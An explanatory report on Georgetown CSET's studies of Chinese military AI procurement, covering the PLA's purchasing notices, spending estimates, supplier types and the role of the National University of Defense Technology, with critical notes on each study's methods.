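# CSET's studies of Chinese military AI procurement and the role of the National University of Defense Technology

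## What are CSET's procurement studies, and what is NUDT?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University, uses public purchasing notices to study how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, acquires artificial intelligence. Its three main reports, from 2021, 2025 and 2026, describe in detail what the PLA buys from outside suppliers but only partly cover the work of the PLA's own university laboratories. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in the southern city of Changsha, is the PLA's leading technical university.

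The imbalance comes from the kind of evidence CSET uses. A military body publishes a purchasing notice when it is looking for a supplier. A laboratory whose own staff write an algorithm or build a robot does not have to issue a tender for it, although it may publish notices for the sensors, computers and software it needs for the work.

CSET opened in January 2019 within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies the security effects of AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, and describes its analysis as nonpartisan. It writes largely for US policymakers, and this shapes the reports. All three discuss American export controls or sanctions, and they focus far more on firms that Washington might restrict than on how Chinese military academies work internally.

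### Intelligentization and military-civil fusion

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), the first of the CSET reports, describes the three phases into which Chinese defense white papers divide the PLA's modernization. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, meant armored vehicles and other modern platforms. Informatization, the main effort since the 1990s, means networks, data and precision weapons. Intelligentization (智能化), the newest phase, refers to warfare built on AI and autonomous systems, and the term entered the white papers in 2015. In 2020 the PLA announced that it had "basically achieved" mechanization and set a goal of becoming fully mechanized and informatized by 2027, its centenary.

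The phases overlap a good deal. Fedasiuk and colleagues quote the analyst Dean Cheng, who observes that some PLA units already use data links and various drones while others are still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the latest of the three reports, describes a force pursuing informatization and intelligentization together. The PLA wants to gather vast amounts of data and have AI analyze them, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. Its core operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", calls for using AI to help find weak points in an opponent's military systems.

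Equipment is the largest part of the PLA's budget. Fedasiuk and colleagues put its share at more than 41 percent in 2017, the last year with detailed figures, compared with 20 percent in the 1960s. Actual military spending is higher than the published budget, which leaves out several major categories.

According to Probasco and colleagues, China's state-owned arms groups have struggled to develop the technologies that intelligentization requires, so the PLA increasingly looks to commercial firms. The policy behind this is military-civil fusion (军民融合), which draws civilian companies, universities and technology into defense work and moves defense technology into civilian use. *Major Expansion*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) tracker of Chinese universities, counts at least 68 universities that officials describe as part of the defense system or that the state's defense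 industry agency supervises.

In its 2025 report, CSET found many newer firms and universities selling AI to the PLA, but said it was unclear whether Beijing's promotion of military-civil fusion was the reason. Firms may have sold to the PLA simply because it had money to spend.

Unlike the universities that the policy targets, NUDT is already a military institution, so the PLA does not need fusion to reach its laboratories. It is also not one of the Seven Sons of National Defense, seven civilian-run universities with close defense ties that come up often in writing on Chinese military technology.

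### How a purchase leaves a public trace

Suppose a naval research unit wants software that picks out ships in satellite images. It may first publish a requirement describing the need, or an inquiry to suppliers. It then publishes a bid solicitation, such as a request for proposal (RFP), inviting companies to compete, and later an award notice naming the winner. More rarely, the unit picks one vendor without considering others and publishes a sole-source notice. It can also amend or cancel its notices.

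Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted 66,207 such notices from March 30 to December 1, 2020. The table gives their totals and the share in each row classified as confidential or secret, calculated from their counts.

| Type of notice | What it signals | Number | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Demand | 5,620 | 52% |
| Inquiry | Demand | 12,931 | 5% |
| Bid solicitation | Demand | 10,691 | 30% |
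| Award after bidding | Supply | 17,239 | 13% |
| Sole-source award | Supply | 3,847 | 8% |
| Modification or annulment | A change of plan | 2,845 | 25% |
| Other | Varies | 13,034 | 48% |

Requirements are the notices in which the PLA describes most directly what it lacks, and more than half of them carry a classification. Awards are much more open. A public award normally includes the requesting unit, the intended end user, the budget and the winner, which makes it the most useful single document for an outside researcher. The goods themselves range from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished CH-4 combat drones. (The running text of *Harnessed Lightning* gives slightly lower totals than its own table: 18,354 public awards, for instance, where the rows add up to 18,573. The difference is about 1 percent, and the analysis proceeds from the lower figure.)

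A request shows what a unit considers a priority or a gap, but it may attract no competent bidder or describe something that nobody can yet build. An award is stronger evidence, because a buyer has committed money and a supplier has agreed to deliver. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat awards as signs of supply and "ultimately, capability", but say only that the PLA "ostensibly received" the goods. An award notice does not prove that the product arrived, that it worked, or that any unit uses it.

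The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public equipment contracts, about a fifth. The other 14,628 came from state-owned defense enterprises and their subsidiaries, the PLA's regional theater commands, and research and academic institutions under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Fedasiuk and colleagues name two of those institutions, the Academy of Military Sciences and NUDT. NUDT therefore appears in CSET's data as a buyer. A notice from NUDT is evidence of what one of its laboratories or offices needed from outside, but only indirect evidence of what the university makes.

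### The three reports

CSET research analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, senior software engineer Jennifer Melot and translation manager Ben Murphy published *Harnessed Lightning* in October 2021. They worked through tens of thousands of Chinese notices, mainly award notices, and identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts. Because the notices contain little technical detail, they also read research papers, company advertisements and articles by PLA officers to judge how the military might use the equipment. CSET put the raw award data on the code-sharing site GitHub so other researchers can check the classification.

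*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* followed in September 2025. It also uses contract awards, but focuses mainly on the sellers. CSET collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, identified 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract, and examined the 338 that had won two or more.

Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul published *China's Military AI Wish List* in February 2026. It covers the same two years from the demand side, using more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs. It concentrates on C5ISRT, the US defense abbreviation for command, control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. It leaves most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, semiconductors and satellites to later studies.

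The 2026 report is the hardest of the three for an outsider to check. The RFPs are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to write to them with questions. The dataset contains nothing classified, and they found no requests for major weapons systems in it. They also note that the PLA published these RFPs to attract Chinese companies, especially ones it had not worked with before, which helps explain why the documents are so explicit. The dataset is therefore skewed toward work that the PLA thought commercial firms could do, and projects the military had already given to its own researchers are unlikely to appear in it.

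### The National University of Defense Technology

NUDT began in 1953 as the PLA's Military Academy of Engineering in Harbin, in China's far northeast. According to NUDT's chronology, it moved south to Changsha, in Hunan province, in 1970 as the Changsha Institute of Technology, and took its present English name in 1978. It is best known abroad for its supercomputers, including Tianhe-2, which was the fastest in the world from 2013 to 2016. In 2015 the US Commerce Department added NUDT to its Entity List, a list of organizations to which exports require a license.

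The present university dates from a 2017 reorganization, part of a wider reform of the armed forces. The Central Military Commission merged the old NUDT with four other military schools, which taught international relations, defense information, communications and electronic engineering, and with the meteorology and oceanography college of a fifth. It also added the 63rd Research Institute, previously part of the commission's Equipment Development Department. *国防科技大学校长调整* (席, 2026), a China Youth Daily article, repeats the university's statement that the rebuilt NUDT answers directly to the commission. The English name stayed the same, but the Chinese name was shortened from 国防科学技术大学 to 国防科技大学, so anyone searching older records needs both Chinese names.

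NUDT both trains officers and does research. It lists 14 colleges and institutes, more than 4,000 faculty, 61 undergraduate programs and three state key laboratories. *招2177人！国防科技大学2026年招收普通高中毕业生计划（生长军官本科学员）发布* (刘, 2026) reported a 2026 intake of 2,177 officer cadets straight from high school, 164 of them women. NUDT's colleges cover fields including computer science, systems engineering, aerospace, electronic science, meteorology and international studies. Because the fields are so varied, NUDT's name on a purchasing notice is weak evidence of AI work unless we know which college or laboratory placed the order.

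The college closest to the subject of CSET's reports is the College of Intelligence Science and Technology (智能科学学院), which works on AI and robotics and is part of the structure that followed the 2017 merger. Its English name misleads many readers because "intelligence" here translates 智能, the capability of a mind or machine, as in "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) and "intelligentization". The intelligence that spies and analysts handle is 情报. A typical paper title, listed in 科学网's *雷勇军已任国防科技大学校长* (2026), concerns how a group of autonomous agents can hold a changing formation when some of them develop faults and their communication links keep switching.

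That paper dates from July 2025, so the college was still using its name then. NUDT has since changed presidents, with Lei Yongjun replacing Li Xiang by late June 2026, as 席 reported. Lei, a specialist in the structural mechanics of solid rocket motors, once headed NUDT's aerospace college and was previously president of the Rocket Force University of Engineering.

Other PLA academies reorganized that autumn. On September 28, 2026, the Army's university for its combat arms inaugurated seven new colleges, including armor, artillery and air defense, according to 央广网's *陆军兵种大学，组建7所学院，名称公布！* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. Two days later, the Army Engineering University opened a College of Unmanned and Intelligent Engineering. InternetUA's *Китай створив військові коледжі для ШІ та безпілотників* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post story, links that college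 to the PLA's growing attention to uncrewed systems and AI. Neither university is part of NUDT, but given these reorganizations, any list of NUDT's colleges from before that autumn should be checked against a current one.

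## What AI does the PLA buy, and how much does it spend?

Drones and other vehicles made up about a third of the PLA's public AI contracts in the eight months of 2020 that CSET studied, and tools for intelligence and surveillance made up nearly a fifth. Most of the contracts were small. CSET estimates that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI in total, but this figure is an extrapolation and much less certain than the contract counts.

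### How CSET found 343 AI contracts

Fedasiuk and colleagues narrowed their 66,207 notices to the 18,354 public equipment awards, then searched the contract names for 14 keywords. Some keywords were specific, such as "artificial intelligence" and "computer vision". Others, including "automatic", "unmanned", "prediction" and "learning", were deliberately broad, to catch contracts with vague titles. The search produced 523 hits.

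Many of these contracts had nothing to do with AI. The Chinese word for "learning" (学习) is part of the term for machine learning, but it also matched contracts for military education, and "automatic" matched contracts for factory machinery. The researchers read the names and descriptions and removed 180 contracts by hand. That left 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards.

Fedasiuk and colleagues defined AI broadly. They included off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution, but excluded drone molds, wing parts and "intelligent welding systems". They counted research on algorithms for calculating how deep a projectile penetrates, but not research on prediction methods for gas turbines. Chinese sellers use "intelligent" (智能) loosely, and the researchers acknowledge that they often could not tell whether a vehicle with that label used machine learning.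 A stricter definition would give a total below 343, but the search would also miss any AI product whose title contained none of the keywords.

The largest buyer was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets and satellites, which awarded 82 of the 343 contracts. The Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and information warfare, awarded 65, the Ground Force 58 and the Navy 51. The Air Force awarded 10 and the Rocket Force 4.

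Fedasiuk and colleagues conclude that the Air Force seems much less interested in buying AI than the Ground Force or Navy. The figures do not really support this. The Air Force published only 199 equipment contracts of any kind, and 5 percent of them were for AI, the same share as for the five service branches together. For all the other buyers, the share works out at about 1 percent.

### What the contracts were for

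The researchers then sorted the 343 contracts by use. The "other" row in the table is the total minus their seven categories.

| Use | Contracts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | A drone swarm for the Ground Force |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% | Software that processes text in several languages |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | Automatic test equipment for satellites |
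| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | A microwave jamming drone |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A drone simulation and training center |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | A decision-making model for battalion and company commanders |
| Automatic target recognition | 14 | 4% | Deep-learning software that detects targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | 12% | Testing of an AI accelerator card |

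Most of the vehicle contracts were for aircraft. Five were for autonomous underwater vehicles, and at least four concerned "intelligent satellites" that can adjust their own orbits or maneuver close to other objects in space. The intelligence contracts covered satellite image analysis, seabed mapping and translation. The Navy's Submarine Academy also bought ship-tracking data in bulk from a commercial supplier.

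In their conclusion, Fedasiuk and colleagues write that a "plurality" of the PLA's equipment contracts relate to information operations and dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum. But in their own counts, information and electronic warfare ranks fourth, with 29 contracts, less than a quarter of the number for vehicles. Some of the 29 may not involve AI, such as those for an automatic switch for optical-fiber lines and a "smart pressurizer". The PLA may well prioritize jamming and blinding American networks, and Fedasiuk and colleagues quote military textbooks and officers' articles to that effect, but the contract counts are not evidence for it.

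The researchers checked their sorting with Elicit, an AI research assistant from the research lab Ought. Elicit learned from the researchers' labels for some contracts and then labeled others. Its labels matched theirs in 50 percent of cases. After one researcher reviewed the disagreements, changed some labels and ran Elicit again, the match rose to 62 percent. The researchers kept their own labels for the remaining 38 percent.

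That is a modest result, since calling every one of the 343 contracts a vehicle contract would match the researchers' labels 35 percent of the time. The second score is also not independent of the first, because the researcher had seen Elicit's answers before changing the labels. Elicit ran on GPT-3, a weak language model by current standards, so some of the errors were probably Elicit's. The gap between vehicles and target recognition is large enough to be reliable, but the order of categories only a few contracts apart is unreliable.

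Secrecy probably distorts the ranking too. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's most important command-and-control projects are classified, which would explain why it published only 15 such contracts despite writing so much about faster decisions. To fill the gap, they used advertisements from companies that name the PLA as a client or partner. Advertisements are weaker evidence than contract awards, and in several cases the researchers could not confirm that any unit had bought the product.

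Target recognition, a field in which NUDT has its own laboratory, was still at an early stage in 2020. Several of the contracts went to universities and state research institutes that were developing the technology. Chinese military and defense-industry researchers reported accuracy above 80 percent in their papers, but many of their algorithms were trained to find stationary targets in overhead images, which is much easier than finding a moving vehicle from the ground.

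### Where the $1.6 billion comes from

The spending estimate takes two steps. China's official defense budget for 2021 was $209 billion. Fedasiuk and colleagues assume that equipment still took the 41 percent it had taken in 2017, which gives about $86 billion. They then assume that AI's share of this money equals its share of public contracts:

$86 billion × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion

The second assumption is the weak one, because it treats a share of contracts as a share of spending. The $86 billion covers warships, aircraft and missiles, but a tally of notices counts a software contract the same as a contract for any of these.

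The result also depends heavily on which contracts the percentage covers. The same method would give $4.3 billion if it used the 5 percent share for the service branches instead of the 1.9 percent share for all buyers.

The prices that the PLA did publish are far lower. Of the 343 contracts, 205 listed a value. They ranged from $1,300, for an alarm system, to $3 million, for a drone data platform, with an average of about $240,000 and a total of about $49 million. (An endnote in *Harnessed Lightning* gives this total as 3.5 billion yuan, evidently a slip for about 350 million: 205 contracts averaging 1.7 million yuan come to roughly that.)

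These prices imply a rough annual figure, which Fedasiuk and colleagues do not calculate. If the contracts without a listed price cost as much on average as those with one, all 343 were worth about $82 million. Scaling eight months up to twelve gives roughly $120 million a year, about a thirteenth of the published estimate. For public contracts alone to reach $1.6 billion a year, the average contract would have to cost about $3 million, as much as the most expensive one in the data.

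The lower figure, $1.6 billion, covers only the public contracts that CSET collected and recognized as AI, and Fedasiuk and colleagues do not claim that their record of public contracts is complete. They call the figure a floor for the PLA's total AI spending because the most expensive projects are probably classified and because, with the technology still emerging, more of the money is likely to be in research budgets than in purchases of finished products.

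Both reasons are plausible, and both suggest that real spending is well above $120 million. But the $1.6 billion estimate is better treated as a guess at the order of magnitude than as a minimum. It could be too high, even after adding the secret projects, if AI accounts for a smaller share of spending on large weapons programs than on small public contracts.

Fedasiuk and colleagues say the PLA probably spends about as much on AI as the US military. They take the upper end of the Chinese range from an earlier CSET estimate, which put Chinese defense-related AI research in 2018 at no more than about $2.7 billion "and possibly much less". That figure is a ceiling on research, while the $1.6 billion is meant as a floor for purchases, so the two do not form a proper range.

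CSET cites studies that estimate the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on uncrewed and autonomous systems. CSET's estimate for China includes drones and other autonomous systems, so the fairer comparison is with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. Most of the Chinese range lies below that, so the claim of parity holds only loosely, if at all.

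### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to find documents about AI for the 2026 study. They excluded medical systems but included anything else that might involve developing or using AI, as well as hardware that might enable it and the collection, processing or labeling of data. The same model translated the documents and extracted the details. The researchers then read a large subset, consulting the Chinese originals, but did not publish an error rate.

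The resulting set of more than 9,000 RFPs also includes requests for price quotations and early announcements of planned purchases. One purchase can generate more than one of these documents, so the set may cover fewer than 9,000 projects.

Many of the requests are for decision-support software, which gathers information for commanders and suggests what to do with it. Some units wanted systems that would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters. Others wanted help allocating resources or coordinating forces. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA has a particular reason to want such tools because it does not fully trust its own officers' judgment.

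The sea is another main theme. PLA units asked for software to combine data from several kinds of sensor and track ships, and for AI to recognize submarines from sonar recordings or help guide torpedoes to a target. They also wanted a lot of basic ocean data, including background noise, salinity and water temperature, which affect how well sonar works. Probasco and colleagues connect these requests to the American advantage in submarines, which would matter in a war over Taiwan. Much of the ocean data is also useful for fishing, weather forecasting and marine science, but the researchers assume a military or security purpose because the buyer is the PLA.

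The space-related requests covered algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit, work out which way it is facing and detect unusual movements. These documents were short, and Probasco and colleagues warn that an "algorithm" in them might be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI involved. The Chinese phrase for "target detection" (目标检测) can also mean just detecting an object. Some of what they list as space targeting may therefore be routine tracking.

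The requests for deepfakes (synthetic or altered video, images and sound) are much more explicit. One unit wanted a searchable library of source material in at least ten languages, with tools to replace faces in videos and generate artificial scenes with speech. Another request was for a detection system with four models and three test datasets. A portable version was intended for Tibet. Probasco and colleagues place these systems within "cognitive domain operations", the PLA's term for influencing what opponents and populations believe and decide. They also include a request for software to map people's social circles online and show how a message spreads through them.

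Other requests are closer to ordinary base security, though on a large scale. One unit sought more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. The PLA also sought tools to scan phones and social media for gambling and the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around China's internet controls. It is often unclear whether the people under surveillance would be soldiers or civilians.

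Probasco and colleagues say that most requests had small budgets, without giving amounts, and that many set deadlines of only three to six months. They think this suggests that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes, trying many things cheaply and expecting some to fail. That seems right for the more ambitious software. For cameras and storage, a short deadline may just mean that the unit was ordering something a supplier already sold.

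A more serious difficulty is that they give no counts by category. They explain that counts could mislead because many requests involve several techniques or tasks, or contain too little detail to classify. This worry is reasonable, given how much trouble the 2020 team had sorting only 343 contracts. But readers are left with words like "many" and "a number of", and can't tell whether the PLA asked for deepfake systems five times or five hundred. Outsiders can't do the count themselves either, though they can with CSET's award data for 2020.

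The two studies also cannot show a trend in the PLA's priorities, because they cover different things. The first counted contract awards, while the second describes requests and largely leaves out vehicles, the biggest category in 2020. Command and control could therefore appear as a minor category in 2020 and a main theme in 2026 even if the PLA's priorities had not changed.

### From a purchase to a system in use

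After a working product arrives, a unit still has to connect it to its other equipment, train people to use it and maintain it. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know whether the requests led to workable systems that the PLA adopted.

CSET's 2025 study includes 2,857 award notices from the same two years as the requests, or about one award for every three requests. The share of requests that led to awards is still unknown, because nobody has matched the two sets and the PLA does not publish every award.

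Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of these came from authors at PLA bodies, including its universities, and 16 from the defense industry. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead.

Data was one of their main worries. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and a model trained on them may fail in battle. Some authors doubted that anyone could label battlefield data reliably, given the confusion of combat and enemy deception.

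The experts also complained about the quality of Chinese sensors, the difficulty of combining radar, sonar and optical data, and communications links too slow to carry large amounts of video. Many did not trust AI systems whose reasoning they could not follow, and some feared that errors could kill civilians or start a war. Their proposed remedies included methods that learn from small samples, simulated data and partnerships with commercial data firms.

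Bresnick cautions that the articles' authors may not have known about the PLA's most advanced work, or may not have been free to write about it. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, which may exaggerate the problems. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so the articles' complaints that AI could handle only narrow tasks are now out of date. But better models alone don't solve other problems, such as records kept on paper and China's lack of combat experience.

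From 2020 to 2022, the experts complained that the PLA struggled to combine data from different sensors and that its underwater sensors were not good enough. In 2023 and 2024, PLA units asked outside suppliers for help with both problems. This supports the view that the requests mainly reflect gaps the PLA was trying to fill.

Evidence of actual use has to come from other sources. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite the Sea-Whale 2000, a Chinese undersea vehicle that completed a 37-day test in the South China Sea in 2020. They also cite reports that the Strategic Support Force had tried resupplying troops by drone from Lhasa. A military parade in China in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Tests and parades show that these machines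 exist, but not how much of their work they can do without a human operator or how many units have them.

CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by McFaul and Bresnick in April 2026, describes newer documents, including requests for commercial language models to analyze data, support cyber operations and coordinate uncrewed vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" such models, but their evidence again consists of procurement documents, which they concede do not allow comprehensive claims about adoption.

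They also announced further reports on the PLA's purchases of language models and its requests for computing power. CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes the February study as the first in a series on what the PLA wants to buy. The follow-ups may not appear soon, since the September 2026 entries in CSET's *Reports* cover other subjects, such as military coalitions and the tracking of AI chips, as do the entries for June and July. The planned analysis of robots and autonomous vehicles would cover what was the PLA's largest category of AI purchases in 2020.

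## Who supplies the PLA with AI?

The PLA buys AI from more private companies than any other type of supplier, but state-owned arms groups win the largest contracts and, among repeat suppliers, receive most of the money. Universities and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the state's main scientific research body, make up a third group. These findings come from CSET's two sets of contract award notices, one from 2020 and one from 2023 and 2024. Few of the suppliers are under American sanctions, and some of what the PLA wants from them depends on American chips.

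### The suppliers of 2020

Of the 343 AI contracts that CSET identified in 2020, 331 named a supplier. Fedasiuk and colleagues counted 273 different suppliers and researched each one using its website, job advertisements and ownership records. They classified 166 of them, or 61 percent, as private companies. Another 24.5 percent were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises (SOEs), 8.8 percent were universities and 2.2 percent were CAS institutes.

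They also write that the PLA gave these private companies 61 percent of its AI contracts, but 61 percent is the companies' share of suppliers (166 of 273). Their share of the 331 contracts must have been at least half, since each company won at least one. The published figures don't allow a more exact estimate.

Most suppliers won a single contract, and none won more than four. The suppliers with four contracts were the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense electronics group; Harbin Engineering University; and two smaller companies, Langfang Rongxiang and Hebei Xintu. Six of the eleven suppliers with three or four contracts were universities, so universities mattered more than their 8.8 percent share suggests.

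Two-thirds of the private companies were founded in 2010 or later. Most had fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital, the money that shareholders have committed to a company. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, science and engineering graduates from elite universities typically start these firms, often in an innovation park run by a university or the local Communist Party. The firms then rely on contracts from the police, PLA units and state arms groups, and many could not survive without the state as a customer.

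A few suppliers were much larger. 4Paradigm, one of China's biggest suppliers of AI to businesses, won the contract for the battalion and company decision-making model. Its largest outside shareholder at the time was the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

### How foreign parts can reach a sanctioned buyer

Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8 percent, were on any of three US government lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that restricts investment, and a Defense Department list of companies with possible links to the Chinese military. A supplier on none of these lists can buy American goods more easily and then resell them to a company that is on one.

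Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua Technology Development was on none of the lists in 2021. In August 2020 it won a contract to supply intelligent sensor equipment to CASC, a rocket and satellite maker that the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. A Chinese business directory describes Zhongtian Yonghua as a dealer in imported instruments, including those of Agilent and Fluke in the United States and Hioki in Japan. Fedasiuk and colleagues use it as an example of a company that buys foreign components and resells them to sanctioned customers. The directory entry makes this likely, but neither document proves that the sensors in this contract were foreign.

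Foreign data can reach the PLA the same way. Elane, which sold ship-tracking data to the Navy's Submarine Academy, advertised ship positions collected by 108 satellites of the American company Orbcomm.

### The 2025 study

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, worked with a larger and later set of awards. They first searched PLA notices for a long list of Chinese terms, such as those for "neural network" and "swarm". They then checked each hit's title against further keyword lists and, as a second test, used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the notice met a written definition of AI-related. A person read the notice and decided only when the two tests disagreed. This left 2,857 notices.

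The definition, which CSET used again in its 2026 study, is broad, and the title keywords include common words such as "data", "server" and "analysis". Some of the 2,857 contracts may therefore be for ordinary information technology. Here too, the researchers checked a subset by hand but gave no error rate.

The language model also extracted the winner and price from each notice. The researchers then checked company websites and registration records, and when a subsidiary acknowledged its parent, they counted its contracts as the parent's. Of the 1,560 winners, they classified only the 338 with at least two contracts.

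The table's counts of state-owned enterprises and their contracts are calculated from CSET's other figures. The contract values cover only contracts with a published price.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
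| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The SOEs won about a quarter of these contracts but 63 percent of the published value. CETC won the most, with 90 contracts. CASC, the arms maker NORINCO, the shipbuilder CSSC and the aircraft maker AVIC each won at least 26.

More than half of the SOEs' money, $132.9 million, went to research institutes that these groups run. For example, CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering won a $5.1 million contract for a big-data system, which is more than any contract in the 2020 data was worth. CSET counts such institutes as SOEs, so the table's last row greatly understates how much of the PLA's AI money goes to research organizations.

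"Nontraditional vendor" is also a looser category than "private company". It means a firm that does not itself report state ownership. The most successful such vendor, with 20 contracts, was iFlytek Digital, whose work included a speech-processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, until 2021, and its new owners were iFlytek executives.

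Sichuan Tengden, which sold its TB-001 combat drone to the Rocket Force, is another nontraditional vendor. Its founder had been deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in the company. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so 243 is best read as an upper limit on how many of the 338 vendors are truly private.

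McFaul and colleagues also compare how often each type of supplier won. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, and SOEs won 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the idea that SOEs face little competition. But they calculated the rates only for organizations that had won at least twice, which leaves out more than 2,200 bidders that never won anything. The notices also list no more than three bidders each. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for a new firm to enter the market, and McFaul and colleagues say that SOEs remain shielded from competition for major weapons.

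The number of AI awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent (the study reports 16 percent). The awards' published value rose by 12.5 percent. Data for the first four months of 2023 are incomplete, and two partial years are not enough to establish a trend.

### Academy institutes and universities

CAS and the Seven Sons won almost half of the research institutions' 423 contracts. CAS won 92, worth $19.8 million, and 44 of its affiliates submitted bids. The Seven Sons, which China's industry ministry oversees, won 114. They are Northwestern Polytechnical University, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. CSET does not name NUDT among the suppliers.

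| Supplier | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 33 | A decision and control system that combines human and machine input |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 15 | Research on controlling a neural network's decision-making module |
| Harbin Engineering University | 10 | A model for replanning the mission of a swarm of undersea vehicles |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | 9 | A simulation controller for robots that handle objects |
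| Tsinghua University | 7 | Software that generates virtual targets for drones |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 7 | A module for analyzing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning |
| CAS Institute of Automation | 5 | Algorithms that distinguish magnetic anomaly signals |
| East China Normal University | 5 | Software that models the surroundings of an uncrewed vehicle |
| Beijing University of Technology | 3 | Prototype hardware for navigation by a swarm |

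Prices were modest. Northwestern Polytechnical's decision system cost about $167,000, although the university also won a contract worth almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm that the notice does not describe. The research institutions' $43.4 million total is less complete than the other suppliers' totals, because 36 percent of the institutions' contracts had no published price, compared with just over 20 percent for the other suppliers.

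Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua are civilian universities, but both have signed cooperation agreements with state arms groups. Other suppliers have no well-known defense ties. McFaul and colleagues checked the 51 universities that had won at least two contracts against the risk ratings in ASPI's tracker. Twenty-nine were rated "high" or "very high", 14 were rated "medium" or "low", and eight were not listed. East China Normal and Nankai, which won three contracts, were both rated "low". A foreign university that chose partners by these ratings would have had no strong warning about 22 of the 51.

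McFaul and colleagues say that the civilian universities' contracts have clear military applications and are not basic research. That seems right for swarm navigation, but it is less clear for the analysis of uncertainty in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because a civilian developer might order the same module. A contract with one laboratory is also very weak evidence about the rest of a large university.

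### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In 2021 CSET reported that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were small private companies rather than the old state arms groups. In 2025 it reported that "legacy" defense organizations lead. The two findings are compatible because the first is about the number of suppliers of each kind and the second is about which individual suppliers win the most. In the 2023 and 2024 data, 72 percent of the repeat winners were nontraditional vendors, but CETC won far more than any of them.

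The later study also credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parents, which cut the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338 and moved the conglomerates up the ranking. It excluded the 1,222 organizations with only one contract, which account for about two-fifths of the notices. The typical supplier in 2020 was a small private company with one contract. If that was still true in 2023 and 2024, the study left out a large part of the private sector.

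The buyers also differed, with state arms groups placing many of the 2020 orders (CASC alone placed 82) and PLA units placing most of those in 2023 and 2024. An arms group that needs one component may buy it from a small specialist, while a military unit that wants a complete system may prefer an arms group. Because the two studies' methods differ in so many ways, they cannot show whether the role of private firms grew or shrank between 2020 and 2024.

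### American chips and Chinese language models

Fedasiuk and colleagues found that PLA units and arms groups bought systems that used advanced processors from the American companies Nvidia and Xilinx, and sometimes bought the chips separately through intermediaries. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but McFaul and Bresnick still describe hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

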